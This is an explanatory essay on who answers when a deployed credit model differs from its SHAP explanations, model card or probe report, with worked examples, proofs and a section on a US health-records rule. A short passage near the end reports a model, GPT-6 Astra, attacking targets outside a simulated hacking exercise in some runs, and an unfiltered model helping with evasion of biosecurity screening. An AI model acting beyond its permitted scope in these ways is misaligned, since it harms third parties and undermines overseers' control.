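# Who answers for the gap between a deployed AI model and its documented explanation

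## What can differ between a deployed model and its explanation?

Lenders, insurers, employers and public bodies use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past data, and a large model has far too many of these numbers for anyone to read off why one applicant got a loan and another did not. The organisations that build and use these models therefore describe them in simpler terms. They score the inputs by importance, write up test results in a short document, or test what information the model's inner layers contain. Researchers call much of this work explainable AI. A surrogate explanation is a set of scores or a small fitted model that stands in for the original model.

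Most people who depend on a model see only a description of it. If the model behaves differently from that description, someone who relied on the description may lose money or be denied a fair hearing. Several bodies of law bear on who must answer for that harm.

### A lender and three documents

In an invented example, a lender with customers in the United States and the European Union licenses a credit model from a vendor. The model is a neural network that estimates an applicant's probability of default from forty facts about them, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability is above a fixed threshold. The deployed model is the exact version on the lender's servers, with its settings and surrounding software. The lender knows it mainly through a model card, a probe report and the reasons printed in refusal letters.

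The reasons come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to give each input an importance value for a single prediction. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. A SHAP summary ranks the inputs by these values, for one applicant or on average over many. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for turning the values into refusal reasons, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and selects the factors with the largest shares of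 the difference. The lender's software follows this procedure for every refusal. The applicant reads the result and decides whether to dispute an entry, pay off a debt or try another lender.

The vendor wrote the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed these one- or two-page records, which list the model's version, its intended and unsuitable uses, its test results for different groups of people, and its known caveats. AI laboratories publish a longer version, the system card. The paper's intended readers ranged from engineers to affected individuals who might use a card to pursue remedies. In this case, the main readers are the lender's buyers, who chose the model partly because of the card, and its risk department, which keeps the card on file as evidence that someone tested the model properly.

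A probe is a second, much smaller model. To build one, the vendor ran data from applicants of known ethnicity through the network, recorded the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to a score) and trained a small classifier to guess ethnicity from them. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers often take a probe's good performance to mean that the information is present and readable, and poor performance to mean that it is missing or unusable. The vendor's probe did barely better than chance, and the vendor reported that the model "does not encode ethnicity". On that basis, the lender's compliance staff decided against further discrimination tests.

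### Five ways the account can fail

The explanation may approximate the model badly. The usual measure is fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model's behavior over a stated set of inputs. Exact SHAP-style calculation quickly becomes computationally demanding as inputs are added. The method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) needs 64 runs of the model for six groups of inputs and one reference applicant. The number doubles with each added group, so forty separate inputs would need about a trillion runs. Suppose the vendor's tool saves time by fitting a simple linear formula to the network and explaining the formula instead. If the formula matches the network well for salaried applicants but poorly for the self-employed, the self-employed get the wrong reasons. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a 2019 test in which the best method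 of scoring inputs only approached 85% agreement with the model it described.

An account can also be accurate and fit other models equally well. The vendor trained several candidate networks before it picked one. Two of them have the same average SHAP summary, with missed payments first and total debt second, yet they refuse different people because one is much harsher on young applicants with little borrowing history. The summary is true of both, so the lender cannot use it to work out which one it bought. Models that make mostly the same predictions can also have different explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compared a linear regression with a random forest, which pools many decision trees, on a diabetes dataset. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for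 a case on which they agreed.

Omitted inputs are harder to spot, because everything in the letter may be true. Suppose the lender's letters have room for only two reasons. Shanklin and colleagues work through such a case, measured in log-odds, a rescaled probability of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit limits together add 4 to the applicant's score, but neither adds anything without the other. A past delinquency adds 3, and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 to each factor, so the letter lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed item. If that figure is a reporting error, the applicant has no reason to check it.

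The explanation may describe an earlier version of the model. The vendor retrained the network in the spring, but the model card in the lender's file describes the previous release. Mitchell and colleagues included a version entry partly so that readers could check whether they had the latest model, but the entry helps only if someone decides that a new version exists. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, points out that it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model, since some models update automatically as new data arrive.

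The explanation can also be false. For example, a lender's refusal letter might list "employment stability" as a reason when it is not among the model's forty inputs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the same example. This can happen without anyone lying, perhaps because an engineer reused a list of stock phrases from the lender's old scorecard. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces misleading explanations to technical limits, human bias and organisational priorities as well as to bad intent.

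Carefully comparing the account with the deployed model should expose a poor approximation, an outdated model card or an invented reason. But an account can have high fidelity to the deployed model and still fit other models too, or leave out information it should contain. The comparison will not expose the first problem, and it may miss the second unless the tester has first decided what the account should contain.

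### Who might answer, and how

Several parties had a hand in the lender's position:

- The developer trained the network and is the only one able to retrain it.
- The vendor is the same firm in its commercial role. It supplied the card and the probe report, and owes the lender whatever the licence promises.
- The operator, here the lender, set the threshold, sends the letters and deals with the applicants.
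- The validator tests the model independently of the people who built it. It may be a team inside the lender or an outside firm.
- An individual signs off the model for use, in this case the lender's chief risk officer.

Bordt and colleagues treat the firm that develops a system and the firm that uses it as a single "creator", because their interests typically align. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to study the conflict between a bank and a refused applicant. They argue that a lender which expects a challenge has no incentive to give real insight into its model, and plenty of room to choose among plausible explanations. But treating the two firms as one hides a second conflict, between the lender and its vendor. The lender knows more about the model than the applicant does, but less than the vendor whose model card it reads. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British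 regulators in which half the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Vendors may also refuse, for proprietary reasons, to explain to an outside validator how a model works, so the lender's chief risk officer may be signing off on a model that nobody at the firm has been able to examine.

"Answering" has more than one meaning too. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's examples of consequences range from amended decisions to civil remedies and fines. For a credit model it helps to separate four things that a party might have to do or undergo:

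- Explaining: the lender gives the applicant the reasons for the refusal, or the vendor shows the lender how the model works.
- Correcting: the lender reissues a wrong letter or reconsiders the application, or the vendor repairs the model or its card.
- Compensating: someone pays the applicant, or the lender, for a loss.
- Being sanctioned: a supervisor fines the lender, or bars the officer who signed.

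The lender might correct the letter without reversing the refusal, or settle a claim without explaining anything. A fine normally does nothing for the applicant who was turned down. The duties may also fall on different parties, since the lender must write the letter but cannot retrain the network.

Publishing a document is not enough for accountability under this definition. Bovens holds that transparency is not sufficient because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum, and that the possibility of sanctions separates the "non-committal provision of information" from being held to account. A model card addressed to everybody, which nobody is entitled to question, therefore provides information but not accountability.

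### Why simplification is not itself a fault

All three of the lender's documents leave things out, and some critics think that is enough to discredit them. Sullivan quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that high-stakes decisions should do without such models. Sullivan replies that scientists routinely distort things on purpose. The ideal gas law treats particles as if they never interacted. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature relate, and at high pressure physicists know to use another equation. Similarly, passengers can find their way with London's Tube map even though it straightens the tunnels.

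Other distortions do harm. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computing time, let deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while deposits from farms travelled much further, which put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. Sullivan judges a simplification by whether it suits its purpose, distorts only what doesn't matter to that purpose, and reaches an audience that knows where the distortions are, rather than by how much it distorts. Few loan applicants know the limits of SHAP the way physicists know those of the gas law, and Sullivan concludes that SHAP and similar methods, as people now use them, often fail this test.

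This seems the right way to judge the lender's letters, though it means that the same letter can be adequate for one purpose but not for another. Shanklin and colleagues say American refusal notices are meant to discourage discrimination, by making lenders state their real grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their position. The letter about the delinquency and the inquiries gives real grounds but is poor advice on what to fix.

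The documents mostly leave open what a reader may infer from an explanation, though much depends on it. Shanklin and colleagues observe that an explanation of this kind is ambiguous. "Too many recent credit inquiries" could mean that the applicant would have got the loan without them, that they were enough for a rejection by themselves, or only that they received a large share when the software divided up the score. The SHAP calculation supports the last reading, but an applicant will probably assume something like the first. Even an exact division of the score can leave the cause unclear. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, a bad result for the group of inputs on revolving credit could reflect heavy use of the limit, a high balance or a low limit, which call for different remedies.

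The vendor's claim that the model "does not encode ethnicity" is a bigger leap, because it rests on a probe's low accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it. The vendor can therefore report its accuracy figure honestly and still be wrong about the model. Even a successful probe would not show that the model uses the information in its predictions, as Belinkov stresses.

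Each document supports less than its reader took from it, and unless a rule or contract shifts the resulting loss, the reader who relied on the document bears it. The applicant spends a year resolving the delinquency and is refused again over a credit-use figure that no letter mentioned. The lender, facing a discrimination claim, produces a probe report and finds that the vendor never promised the report was correct.

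## Why can very different models share the same SHAP explanation?

The vendor's two candidate networks refused different people, even though their average SHAP summaries were the same and had been calculated correctly. A SHAP explanation reduces a model's behaviour to one number per input variable, and very different models can produce the same numbers.

### How SHAP divides a score

The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, with the applicant's inputs as the players. To share out the difference between the applicant's score and an average one, the software needs a figure $v(S)$ for every group $S$ of inputs. In one common version, this is the model's average score when the inputs in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among a reference group of people. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the share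 of input $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the full set of inputs. The bracket on the right is the change in the average score when the software fixes input $i$ at the applicant's value after fixing those in group $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly that group comes before $i$. So the calculation amounts to fixing the applicant's inputs one at a time, noting how far each one moves the average score, and averaging those movements over all possible orders.

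The shares always add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, a property researchers call completeness or efficiency. This makes a SHAP explanation look like an itemised bill, which is much of its appeal to a lender. But a correct total does not show how the score would change if one of the inputs changed.

### Two models, one explanation

Suppose the credit model has only two inputs, both yes/no risk factors: a missed payment in the past year ($x_1$) and card balances near the limit ($x_2$). Half of all applicants have each factor, independently of the other. Model A's score is $x_1 + x_2$. Model B gives every applicant 2/3 and adds 4/3 if both factors are present. The lender refuses any applicant who scores above 0.8.

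| Applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0, accepted | 2/3, accepted |
| One factor | 1, refused | 2/3, accepted |
| Both factors | 2, refused | 2, refused |

Both models have an average score of 1 and give a score of 2 to an applicant with both factors, so SHAP divides one point between the two factors in each model. Under A, fixing the first factor raises the average from 1 to 1.5, and fixing the second raises it to 2. Under B, fixing the first factor raises the average only to 4/3, because half of the people in the comparison lack the other factor, and fixing the second adds the remaining 2/3. Each factor comes first in one of the two orders, so its SHAP value under B is the average of 1/3 and 2/3, which is 0.5, the same as under A.

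The applicant gets the same letter whichever model the lender bought, and it lists two reasons of equal weight. After the applicant pays down the cards, the score drops to 1 under model A, and the lender refuses again. Under model B it drops to 2/3, and the applicant gets the loan. Model B's penalty is a joint effect, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example, where the letter left out the credit-use figure. SHAP splits the penalty evenly between the two reasons, so it looks the same as two separate effects.

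The lender could tell these models apart by their refusal rates, because A refuses three-quarters of applicants and B only a quarter. It could also compare SHAP values for other people. For example, an applicant whose only problem is a missed payment gets 0.5 and −0.5 under A, but 1/6 and −1/2 under B. The lender could even rebuild the whole model from the average score and the SHAP values of every possible applicant, but only because each applicant's values and the average add up to a score that it could have read off the model directly. The applicant can't make these comparisons, because they have only one explanation and no access to the model.

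### A proof that covers neural networks

Model B is a toy, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their theorem applies to every method of assigning values to inputs that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the inputs have no joint effects on the model's score, each gets the same value as it would in a model containing that input alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the case at hand.

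Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The default hypothesis is that the score rises with income within a stated interval around the applicant's present income, and the alternative is that it falls. The applicant has to choose between them using only the SHAP values. Any rule for choosing has two success rates:

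- Specificity is the chance that the rule keeps the default hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the chance that the rule rejects the default hypothesis when the alternative is true.

Sensitivity and specificity are both worst-case figures here, taken over every model that fits the hypothesis in question. Someone who ignores the SHAP values and rejects the default hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For anyone who guesses this way, the two rates add up to 1, however often they reject. According to the theorem, no rule based on SHAP values can bring the sum above 1, which is the sense in which SHAP does "no better than random guessing".

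The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model with a single input, such as income. The input's SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference group. Bending the model's curve where other people's incomes lie changes that average, and can move the SHAP value to any figure without changing the curve near the applicant, whatever its shape there. A model whose score rises with income near the applicant can therefore have the same SHAP value as one whose score falls, and two models that are identical near the applicant can have different SHAP values.

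The theorem's two assumptions guarantee that this bending is possible. First, the input can vary around the applicant's value, and the reference group includes people just outside the interval in question (a single training example is enough). Second, the class of models includes functions that follow the chosen curve inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. The published proof is for continuous inputs such as income, so yes/no factors like those in Models A and B need a separate calculation.

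A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads people in practice, because real training may never produce the models it describes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a family of very simple one-input curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (one of them credit approvals) and three of images. For twenty test cases, they moved individual inputs up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether the SHAP values had correctly predicted the better direction and identified the inputs to which the model was most sensitive.

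On almost every dataset and task, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, such as its gradient (the slope of the output at that point), sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted the better direction using only whether the SHAP value exceeded some threshold. That rule would often fail even for a linear model, where an input's SHAP value is its weight times the applicant's difference from the average, so the sign flips for people below the average. A reader who knew the average could correct for this, but the theorem holds even with such corrections. An applicant would use roughly the same crude rule, since refusal letters seldom include the averages.

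Linear models are an exception. Anyone who knows each feature's average can recover a linear model's weights from the SHAP values and predict the effect of every change exactly, which is part of the case for simpler models. For infinitesimal changes, the gradient gives the right answer, but SHAP can still fail because its values also depend on how the model treats people very different from the applicant.

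Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times to answer it. They prove that this works for detecting whether an input matters. If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output worth noticing, $\delta$ the distance the input may move and $L$ a known limit on how steeply the output can change, then $n$ runs at random points detect a real effect with probability at least

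$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, a 5% movement and a 1% effect, five runs detect the effect of a single input 92% of the time. For ten inputs moving together, getting above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A lender can probably afford 20,000 runs of a credit model, and whether it should have to make them is a question of what operators owe. It may not know $L$, however, unless the vendor can supply it.

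### One model, many SHAP explanations

Conversely, a single model has many SHAP explanations. The formula needs the average score when some inputs are missing, but the model cannot run without them, so the software has to fill them in, and the explanation depends on how it does so. Vendors of explanation software can cite a mathematical proof that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the proof does not single out one explanation, because the method is unique only after someone has decided how to fill in the missing inputs.

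*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much that decision matters with two invented models for hiring furniture movers. One hires any man, and the other hires only men who are good at lifting. In the imaginary data, 90% of applicants are men and no woman is a good lifter. The table gives the values that four Shapley-based methods assign to sex and lifting for a man who lifts well.

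| How the method fills in missing inputs | Model that hires any man (sex / lifting) | Model that hires men who lift well (sex / lifting) |
|---|---|---|
| From people who share the known inputs (SHAP as first defined) | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.028 / 0.472 |
| From everyone in the data (KernelSHAP) | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.050 / 0.450 |
| Each input separately, from its own distribution (QII) | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.075 / 0.475 |
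| All possible values equally likely (IME) | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.375 / 0.375 |

These are exact calculations, so none of the variation comes from approximation error. In the top row, lifting gets half the credit in a model that ignores it, because everyone who lifts well in these data is a man. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a model that seems to weigh strength and sex equally. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. The seven unused inputs got non-zero credit when they filled in missing values from patients with matching values, but none when they used a fixed baseline case.

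A baseline removes that problem, but someone has to choose it. Bordt and colleagues built a small example with two groups of people and one classifier. When they used one group as the reference, nearly all of the attribution for a person in that group fell on one input. When they used the whole dataset instead, the attribution moved almost entirely to the other input. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* makes a related point: values that add up exactly account for the comparison the lender specified, but do not show that the lender chose an appropriate one. The lender in the running example compares applicants with an approved profile, and a different profile could change the reasons in the letter.

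Chance can also change the explanation. With forty inputs, the software samples from the possible combinations rather than trying them all, so two runs can differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example from German Credit, a standard dataset of a thousand loan applicants. The three top-ranked inputs changed completely between runs, even though the model and the refusal stayed the same and the model was highly confident. More computation reduces this kind of error. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 reference cases, and from 0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Even the more precise average was misleading. The hour had the largest effect of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative effects mostly cancelled out in the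 average.

### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

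Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has twenty inputs, than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven, and more still on text. But SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the case) ranked image regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers also surveyed practitioners, showing them pairs of conflicting explanations and asking which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioner either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

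While that research compared different explanation methods on the same model, more recent studies apply the same method to different models. They start from a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform about equally well on a task but work differently. Explanations of these models should therefore differ too. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) makes this a requirement for a good explanation. A high rate of disagreement between explanations therefore does not by itself show that SHAP has failed, but it does mean that whoever chooses the model also determines the reasons given for its outputs.

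In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a car would do next from the objects around it. They kept 100 tree-based models and 32 neural networks, each within 5% of the best performance of its kind. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between the models' SHAP rankings of more than forty inputs was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. The tree-based models agreed much more about which inputs belonged at the top. Since a refusal letter lists only a few reasons, this is somewhat reassuring for a lender that uses a tree-based model, but much less so for one that uses a neural network.

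The largest study, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. For each dataset, it compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression, a linear model, on cases where all five gave the same yes/no answer. The correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On census data about income, the tree-based model's main reasons were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age, so an audit for sex discrimination might flag one model and pass the other.

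Thackshanaramana calls these models "prediction-equivalent", which overstates their similarity. They agreed on a yes/no label for the case at hand, but not necessarily on the score, and the logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the others. A linear model cannot represent joint effects, so we should expect its explanations to differ from the others'. In a follow-up experiment, pairs of XGBoost models, which are tree-based, agreed perfectly when trained with different random seeds. Thackshanaramana treats this as proof that the type of model drives the disagreement. But XGBoost does no random sampling with its default settings, so those pairs were probably identical models.

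The comparison by model type is more relevant to the lender because the vendor's candidates were all neural networks. Pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons, against 10% for pairs of tree-based models. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the agreement among several candidate models for each case, and treating the explanation as tentative if the average is low. The vendor could do this, but the lender could not because it received only the winning model.

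Other evidence is milder. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two small datasets, house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. SHAP gave any two of these models different top inputs only 10–12% of the time. When the top input was the same, changing it moved both predictions in the same direction nearly always for house prices and in 86% of cases for wine.

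SHAP did worse on finer questions in the same tests. When it ranked different inputs first for two models, the models' actual sensitivity did not match that difference in at least two-thirds of cases, which suggests that SHAP itself produced much of the disagreement. Around 30% of the inputs that SHAP ranked as irrelevant still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation when Spieker and colleagues altered them. They point out that all the inputs may have mattered, which a ranking cannot show.

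These figures are hard to combine because each study used its own measure and its own definition of "equally good". They do suggest that neural networks and long lists of inputs increase disagreement, and the lender has both. More data may help. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that explanations within a Rashomon set tend to become more stable as the training data grow. But Thackshanaramana argues that no amount of data would close the gap between linear and tree-based models as long as the world being modelled contains joint effects.

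### Choosing a convenient explanation

This ambiguity is a nuisance for researchers, but Bordt and colleagues argue that it is an opportunity for a lender facing a challenge. The lender, or its vendor, picks the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference group. Each choice can change the stated reasons, and an expert could defend several options for each. The lender can therefore arrive at reasons that suit it without lying or breaking any technical rule. A judge or regulator who investigated would find a respectable method applied correctly.

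Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so no one can check the stated reason against it. Methods that give the smallest change needed for approval have the same problem. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than a hundred such explanations for each person under a common type of model, and fewer than half of those that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so an outsider who saw only the explanations might not notice that the model had learned nothing.

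Bordt and colleagues think that having an examiner police the lender by checking its explanations would defeat the purpose. The examiner must be able to run the model to check that the explanations relate to it at all, and anyone who can run it would do better to test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups. This seems right for an examiner looking for discrimination, but it doesn't help an applicant, who cannot run the model and needs some reason to work with. The argument is also somewhat weaker if someone other than the lender fixes the method and the reference group in advance, although the choice of model would still shape the reasons.

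Rawal and colleagues note that explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, and they propose a way to check an explanation's quality without a "true" explanation to compare it with. The check takes the inputs the explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar on those inputs, and measures how well the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. This would catch an explanation built on inputs unrelated to the model's output. But an input that is only correlated with the one the model uses could also pass, and the check does not measure what would happen if the applicant changed an input.

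### What SHAP can still do

SHAP can still help developers improve their own models. A large SHAP value for the applicant's reference number, for example, probably means something has gone wrong in the data, which the developer can then investigate by other means. Bordt and colleagues accept this use because a developer debugging a model has no reason to pick a flattering explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification.

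Merrick and Taly address this ambiguity by arguing that a SHAP explanation always compares a case with some set of reference cases, so the person who wants the explanation should choose that set deliberately. One of their examples is a high-income borrower from Lending Club, an American lending company, whose predicted default score of 0.28 was too high for a loan. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a SHAP value of zero to two decimal places, and most of the difference came from recently opened accounts. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, recent accounts still contributed most, but the other three inputs had values of 0.02 to 0.03. Someone refused a loan would presumably want the second comparison.

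The lender could adopt this with little effort by naming the comparison group in its letters and keeping it the same for everyone. The letter would then give a definite account of how the model's formula divides the gap between this applicant and accepted applicants. The applicant with the missed payment and the full credit cards would still not know whether paying down the cards would be enough. To find that out, the lender has to change that one input and run the model again.

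## What do model cards and probes leave out?

The lender can answer a question about one applicant by running the model again. To learn how the model behaves across thousands of applicants, it depends on tests that the vendor ran before the sale and described in the model card and the probe report. Even if the vendor recorded every result honestly, the two documents leave out whatever the vendor did not test and anything that has changed since.

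### What a model card contains

Mitchell and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under standard test conditions. Developers of machine-learning models had neither standard tests nor a standard way to report results. The proposed card covers the model's version, uses, test results and caveats, as well as factors that may affect performance (such as the groups of people involved), metrics, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations.

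The proposal's strictest requirement is to report results for different groups, including people who belong to two groups at once. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 discrimination suit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory jobs. A credit model's card could hide the same pattern if it gave one refusal rate for women and another for Black applicants, but none for Black women.

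Other model card entries are less strict. Developers need not reveal proprietary techniques, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that details of the training data may be impossible to provide. A vendor can therefore follow the proposal without disclosing whose loans the model was trained on.

Even a complete model card consists mostly of averages. Suppose two of the vendor's candidate networks each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 test applicants. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, the networks disagree about 200 applicants, yet both cards show 90% accuracy. Results by group narrow the range of models that fit a card, but someone has to choose the groups and may leave out the self-employed.

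### How completely developers fill cards in

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards there and found that developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90% included the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and fewer than 20% gave details on interpretability.

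The two studies seem to conflict on evaluation. The larger one probably included many more hobby projects, and naming a metric is also easier than writing a proper evaluation section. In both studies, though, developers were more likely to describe how they had built a model than where it might fail.

The largest AI companies have become less open, at least by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them out of 100 on what they disclose publicly about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the 2025 edition added indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers, which is mildly encouraging for the lender, whose vendor also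 sells to businesses. But so did companies that prepared their own reports and engaged with the index's staff, so the index partly measures effort. Like the two studies of Hugging Face, it counts what developers disclose, so false entries can count as much as true ones.

### The US health rule

American health regulators briefly required something like a model card. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a final rule, ONC (2024) revised its certification criterion for software that supports clinical decisions. From January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make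 31 "source attributes" available to its users. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. The duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a hospital that bought a tool elsewhere did not benefit.

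In December 2025, ONC proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all of the "model card" requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

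ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule still removed the model cards. Most of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect in late December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

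The point about clinical utility has some merit, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alert will not read 31 entries. A hospital's buyers and safety staff were more likely to use them, but they had had access for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. That seems too short a time to conclude much from a lack of evidence.

### How a true card stops matching the model

The gap probably arises most often from an update, like the vendor's retraining of the credit model in the spring. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it launched in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI publishes system cards for big new launches. It expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and later admitted that the release notes contained too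 little information.

In a document on its August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most usage happens there, and capability tests at the highest. This is sensible, but it means the safety results do not show how the models behave at the highest settings.

The operator's instructions can make an even larger difference. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

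Safeguards around the model have a similar effect. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of a later model, all with the same trained weights. An early version without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests for help evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards always refused.

The most important setting for the lender's credit model is the threshold. Suppose the vendor tested the network with a cut-off at a 10% probability of default and found that it refused men and women equally often, but the lender uses a cut-off of 6%. If a larger share of women than men score between 6% and 10%, the lender will refuse women more often, even though every figure on the card is correct. Mitchell and colleagues include decision thresholds among the entries on a card, so a careful buyer could notice the difference.

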